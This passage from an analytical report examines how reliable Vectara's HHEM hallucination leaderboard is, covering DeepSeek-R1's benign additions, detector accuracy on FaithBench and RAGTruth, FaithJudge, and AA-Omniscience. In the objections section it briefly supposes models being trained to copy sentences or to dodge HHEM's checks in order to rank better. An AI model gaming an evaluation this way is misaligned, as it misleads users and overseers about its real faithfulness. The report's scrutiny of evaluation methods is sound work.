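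The follow-up, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, examined what R1 added. Given two sentences about the television show *Weekly Idol*, R1 called it a South Korean show, which is true but was not in the text. R1 also called the plants in the "grow house" police report cannabis, as Google's PaLM had done in 2023. Vectara counted such additions as "benign" hallucinations. This category comes from the benchmark FaithBench and covers details that the source does not support but that a reader would accept or welcome because general knowledge or logic supports them.

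To check HHEM's results, Vectara picked 50 documents at random from those where HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries. Five people reviewed both summaries of each document.

| Model | Hallucinated, out of 50 | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

Without the benign additions, R1 and V3 hallucinated almost equally often, so a reader who cares only about false or misleading statements would have little reason to prefer V3 on this evidence. However, the sample leaves out every document on which HHEM rated the two models alike, and Vectara acknowledged that this may have inflated R1's share of benign hallucinations.

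The review also suggests why the LLM judges scored the models so similarly. When Vectara simply asked a judge whether a summary contained hallucinations, its answers matched the human reviewers' on only 14% of R1's summaries, so it must have passed most of the summaries they flagged. Telling the judge to check each sentence raised agreement to 78%. HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88%.

HHEM did less well on V3, agreeing with the reviewers 70% of the time. If both percentages refer to these 50 documents, HHEM must have missed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries that reviewers had marked as hallucinated. HHEM therefore showed a wider gap between R1 and V3 in this sample than the reviewers did, though the reviewers still found far more hallucinated summaries from R1 than from V3.

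#### Is the reasoning itself to blame?

R1 might add details because its intermediate steps bring outside knowledge into the summary. Vectara tested this by having V3 write summaries using R1's steps. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3% with the steps and 3.9% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. When Vectara instead added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce.

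When V3 was given R1's reasoning, it did not pick up R1's tendency to add unsupported content, so the reasoning steps alone don't seem to cause the problem. Vectara hypothesized that R1's training had made it "overhelp" by adding details that seemed relevant, which fits the benign additions. Having R1 summarize the same documents without writing any reasoning steps would be a further test. If it still added as much, the tendency would have to come from its training.

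The GPT-5 results are harder to fit into one explanation because more reasoning went with a lower hallucination rate for GPT-5 on the original set but a higher one for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 set. Perhaps extra reasoning helps a model check its summary against a short document, but leads it to draw more of its own conclusions, which the new prompt forbids, when the document is long and difficult. The two comparisons can't confirm this because they involve different models and settings. Vectara could test it by comparing GPT-5.2's two settings on only the shortest articles in the 2025 set. If the explanation is right, the high setting should no longer have a higher rate on those articles.

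## How far the scores can be trusted

Every rate on the leaderboard depends on HHEM's verdicts. Researchers have found that these verdicts often differ from the judgments of people who read the same documents and summaries.

A detector is usually measured by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on consistent ones. A detector that labeled every summary consistent would score 100% on the consistent summaries and 0% on the hallucinated ones, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than random guessing.

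### HHEM against human readers

Tamber and colleagues tested the open versions of HHEM on four collections of human-labeled summaries. They include AggreFact, whose summaries come from models older than ChatGPT; RAGTruth, whose summaries come from early chatbot models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2; and TofuEval, which contains summaries of meetings.

The fourth collection, FaithBench, is deliberately difficult. Its creators took 75 articles from the leaderboard's original set, choosing those on which five detectors disagreed most about the summaries. People then marked hallucinations in summaries of each article by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave each hallucination one of three labels:

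- Unwanted: the summary contradicts the article or adds something unsupported.
- Benign: the article doesn't contain the detail, but general knowledge supports it.
- Questionable: the annotator could not clearly decide.

Of the 750 summaries, 396 were unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent, based on the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave. Ordinary articles would produce far fewer hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues used only the unwanted and consistent summaries for the accuracy test.

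The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries. The last column is for GPT-4o used as a judge with a prompt from Google's FACTS method.

| Test set | HHEM-1.0-Open | HHEM-2.1-Open | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 78.9% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| RAGTruth (summaries) | 53.4% | 64.4% | 82.6% |
| TofuEval (meetings) | 56.5% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| FaithBench | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.9% |

HHEM-2.1-Open did best on the oldest summaries and barely beat chance on FaithBench. Its 64.4% on RAGTruth is low for a detector that Vectara trained partly on other examples from the same collection. It improved on HHEM-1.0-Open everywhere except AggreFact, which suggests that Vectara's published rates became more accurate after it changed detectors in 2024. Although HHEM-2.1-Open is very small, only one other detector trained for this task had a higher average on whole summaries, and that one has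 7 billion parameters.

FaithBench puts HHEM-2.1-Open at a disadvantage because its articles were chosen using disagreements among five detectors, including HHEM. HHEM's errors there are still informative because they were mostly misses. Tamber and colleagues also report a macro F1 score of 32.9%, a measure that weighs misses and false alarms differently. Together with the number of summaries in each group, the two scores imply that HHEM caught only about 8% of the unwanted summaries, roughly 30 of 396, and wrongly flagged 2% or 3% of the consistent ones.

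The leaderboard scores each summary as a whole. Breaking summaries into separate claims and checking each one raised HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it to 60.9% on TofuEval.

### Tests of the commercial version

None of these figures are for the commercial detectors, which Vectara uses for the 2025 set. In Vectara's own test on RAGTruth, the commercial HHEM-2.1 had an F1 score more than 30% higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4's with a plain prompt. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that contain hallucinations, with recall, the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags.

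*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from an outside test of Vectara's commercial service, run on two relabeled versions of RAGTruth with the leaderboard's cutoff of 0.5.

| Test set | Answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | 408 | 100% | 26.9% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 2,675 | 89.4% | 60.8% |

When HHEM flagged an answer, it was nearly always right, but it missed almost three quarters of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++ and about two fifths in RAGTruth-Enhance. These figures may not apply to the leaderboard, because both collections contain answers to questions as well as summaries, and the models that wrote them date from 2023 or earlier. Yu and colleagues were also presenting a rival detector, which had higher recall than HHEM on both sets but lower precision.

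Part of the difference between Vectara's result and this one may come from the labels. In the 408 answers that became RAGTruth++, the original annotators had marked 86 hallucinated passages, and a second round of annotation found 865. For RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues used a language model to look for disagreements with the original labels, then reviewed 1,546 answers by hand and ended up with 1.68 times as many hallucinated cases. If a hallucination is unlabeled, a detector that misses it is scored as correct and one that flags it is scored as wrong, so incomplete labels favor lenient detectors over strict ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, reviewed the existing benchmarks for detectors and found that none had all the properties it should.

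### How detector errors change a rate

Misses lower the observed rate, the one that Vectara publishes, and false alarms raise it. The formula from the comparison of HHEM-1.0 and HHEM-2.1 applies here too:

observed rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries, and the detector catches 60% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would flag 30 of the 50 hallucinated ones and 19 good ones. The observed rate would be 4.9%, close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the good summaries, the observed rate would be 7.75%, and most of the flagged summaries would be good.

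Anyone who knew r and f could work backwards to the true rate:

h = (observed rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The estimated true rate depends heavily on r, the share of hallucinated summaries HHEM catches, and f, the share of accurate summaries it wrongly flags. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 8.7% on the 2025 set in October 2026. If r is 60%, its true rate would be 6.7% with f at 5%, or 11.6% with f at 2%. If HHEM performed as it did on RAGTruth++, where it caught 26.9% of hallucinations with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 32%. Nobody has published r and f for the 2025 articles, so the leaderboard's percentages are not reliable estimates of how many summaries a careful reader would reject.

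Rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves, but only if r and f are the same for every model and r is larger than f. A model with a higher true rate then always has a higher observed rate, although the gaps between models shrink. With r at 60% and f at 2%, a true gap of 5 points appears as 2.9.

The leaderboard can rank models in the wrong order if its detector, HHEM, catches a larger share of one model's hallucinations than another's. Suppose model A hallucinates in 8% of its summaries, but subtly. HHEM catches 40% of these summaries and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, for an observed rate of 4.1%. Model B hallucinates in only 5%, but more obviously. HHEM catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, for an observed rate of 5.9%. The leaderboard would then rank A, the worse model, above B.

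In Vectara's review of 50 documents, HHEM caught at least 40 of DeepSeek-R1's 46 hallucinated summaries but at most 7 of DeepSeek-V3's 19, so the share it catches does seem to vary between models. The review exaggerates the difference because it included only documents on which HHEM had flagged just one of the two models. A fair estimate would need human labels on a random sample of each model's summaries.

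### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with FaithJudge, an LLM judge that checks whether a summary is consistent with its source article. Its prompt includes other models' summaries of that article, in which people have marked and labeled the hallucinated passages. To test it on FaithBench, they gave it nine annotated summaries of an article and had it judge the tenth.

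With OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best result without FaithJudge's examples was 68.8%, from the same model. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%).

The examples help because many hallucinations are small changes of wording. In one case from Tamber and colleagues, an article about an explosion at a chemical plant described the chemical paraxylene as "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok 3's summary dropped "reportedly". The article also stated that there had been "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion, but the summary stated that there were no casualties.

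FaithJudge is more accurate, but that isn't enough to make it suitable for measuring low hallucination rates. If it wrongly flagged 13% of good summaries on easy documents too, a model with a true rate of 5% would appear to have one of about 17%. It probably flags fewer good summaries on easier text, but we can't tell from the FaithBench results. It also works only on articles that people have already annotated, so Vectara couldn't simply apply it to the 7,731 articles in the 2025 set.

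#### Rankings

Tamber and colleagues compared how FaithJudge and the HHEM leaderboard ranked FaithBench's ten models with the ranking from human labels, counting all three kinds of hallucination. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and the leaderboard reversed 16. A random order would reverse 22 or 23 on average, so the leaderboard did better than chance but still got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

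This comparison favors FaithJudge, which judged the same articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard's ranking came from a much larger set. With only 75 articles per model, chance also affects the human ranking. Even so, 16 reversals is a poor result for a table that people use to choose between models.

Nine models with published rates from both HHEM and FaithJudge give a better impression of the leaderboard. The HHEM column shows rates on the original set in August 2025. FaithJudge's rates, also from 2025, cover four groups of tasks.

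| Model | HHEM-2.1 | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 28.4% |

The two methods rank only 4 of 36 pairs of models differently, and in all four the HHEM rates are less than half a point apart. Two automated methods can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with people. But it suggests that HHEM can separate models whose rates are far apart, even if it can't rank models whose rates are close.

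#### Why GPT-4o has two such different rates

GPT-4o's 15.9% under FaithJudge is more than ten times its 1.5% on the original set. The tasks account for much of the difference. FaithJudge flagged 81 of GPT-4o's 511 responses:

| Task | Flagged responses |
|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench articles | 29 of 72 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 15 of 150 |
| RAGTruth question answering | 7 of 139 |
| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 30 of 150 |

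The FaithBench articles are deliberately difficult. Tamber and colleagues also removed every RAGTruth source on which no model had hallucinated, and they counted invalid responses as hallucinations. The number of responses flagged also depends on the judge, and ranged from 31 to 71 when they had three different models judge the same responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The FaithBench articles allow a rough check of GPT-4o's published rate of 1.5%, since they come from the leaderboard's original set of roughly 1,000 documents. If FaithJudge was right about all 29 summaries it flagged, GPT-4o's rate on the original set would be about 2.9% even if it made no other mistakes. Some of the 29 could be false alarms, and the two tests may have used different releases of GPT-4o, but the published rate is probably too low.

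### Objections and replies

Even with a perfect detector, a program that copied sentences from the article would have a hallucination rate of 0%, as Vectara concedes. The current prompt's length limit prevents copying a whole article, but not copying a few sentences. Tamber and colleagues reply that hallucinations remain common in practice, so the test still measures a real problem. That is true as long as AI companies don't train their models to copy for a better rank.

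The rate also doesn't measure whether a summary is useful. "The article discusses a company's results" would count as free of hallucination, though it leaves out the results. Tamber and colleagues treat quality as a mostly separate question, which is reasonable for researchers studying faithfulness. But buyers can't separate the two as easily, because a model can lower its rate by writing vaguely. The table's column of average summary lengths is only a partial check on this.

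The leaderboard counts harmless additions the same as harmful ones, and for DeepSeek-R1 they made up most of the hallucinations that reviewers found. Yu and colleagues give a good reason for being this strict. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, a model may remember that such plans usually do, but plans differ and change, so the answer has to come from the company's current documents. A detail that seems harmless in a news summary could be a false promise here. For general reading, though, a rate that left out harmless additions would be more useful, and HHEM's single score can't provide one.

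Vectara keeps the 2025 articles private, which limits tuning by AI companies but also limits outside checks of HHEM's verdicts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, releases some questions from its AA-Omniscience set, keeps the rest private and compares the scores on each part. Across 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Vectara could release a few hundred articles with their summaries and make the same comparison.

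Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It ended its announcement of the 2025 set by recommending its paid detector and a product that corrects hallucinations. In the August 2025 table, Vectara (2025) used its own detector to rank its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth. In the company's favor, it released an open version of HHEM and the summaries from the original set, and its researchers published the FaithBench results that make HHEM look weak. But if a company used HHEM to train or correct a model, that model could avoid the errors HHEM catches while still making the ones it misses. Only a different detector or human readers could find those errors.

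### Summaries and general truthfulness

Vectara claims that hallucination in summaries is a good analogue of a model's overall truthfulness. Readers can compare this claim with results from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to measure whether a model recalls facts correctly and admits when it doesn't know them. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the model has no source document to follow.

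Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines its hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 16 wrong, and partly answers or declines the other 384, its rate is 16 ÷ 400, or 4%. A model that got 900 right and the other 100 wrong would have a rate of 100%.

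Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, has the lowest rate on this test, 4%. On Vectara's 2025 set, in the table of 22 October 2026, its rate was 12.1%. The two percentages measure different things, so the model's rank in each table is more informative than the gap between them. Although it ranks first on this test, on Vectara's set it does worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (7.0%), GPT-4.1 (5.6%) and Llama 3.3 70B (4.1%).

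Argon shows that a model can be unusually good at not guessing and still have a high rate of unsupported content in its summaries. But one model can't establish how closely the two rates are related across all models, and Vectara may have tested Argon at a different setting.

AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard reward different behavior. A model can do well on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer when it is unsure. It has no similar reason to decline when summarizing a readable article, and it has to keep to the text even where it knows more. Broad knowledge can hurt its score on Vectara's test, because Vectara counts a true detail added from memory as a hallucination.
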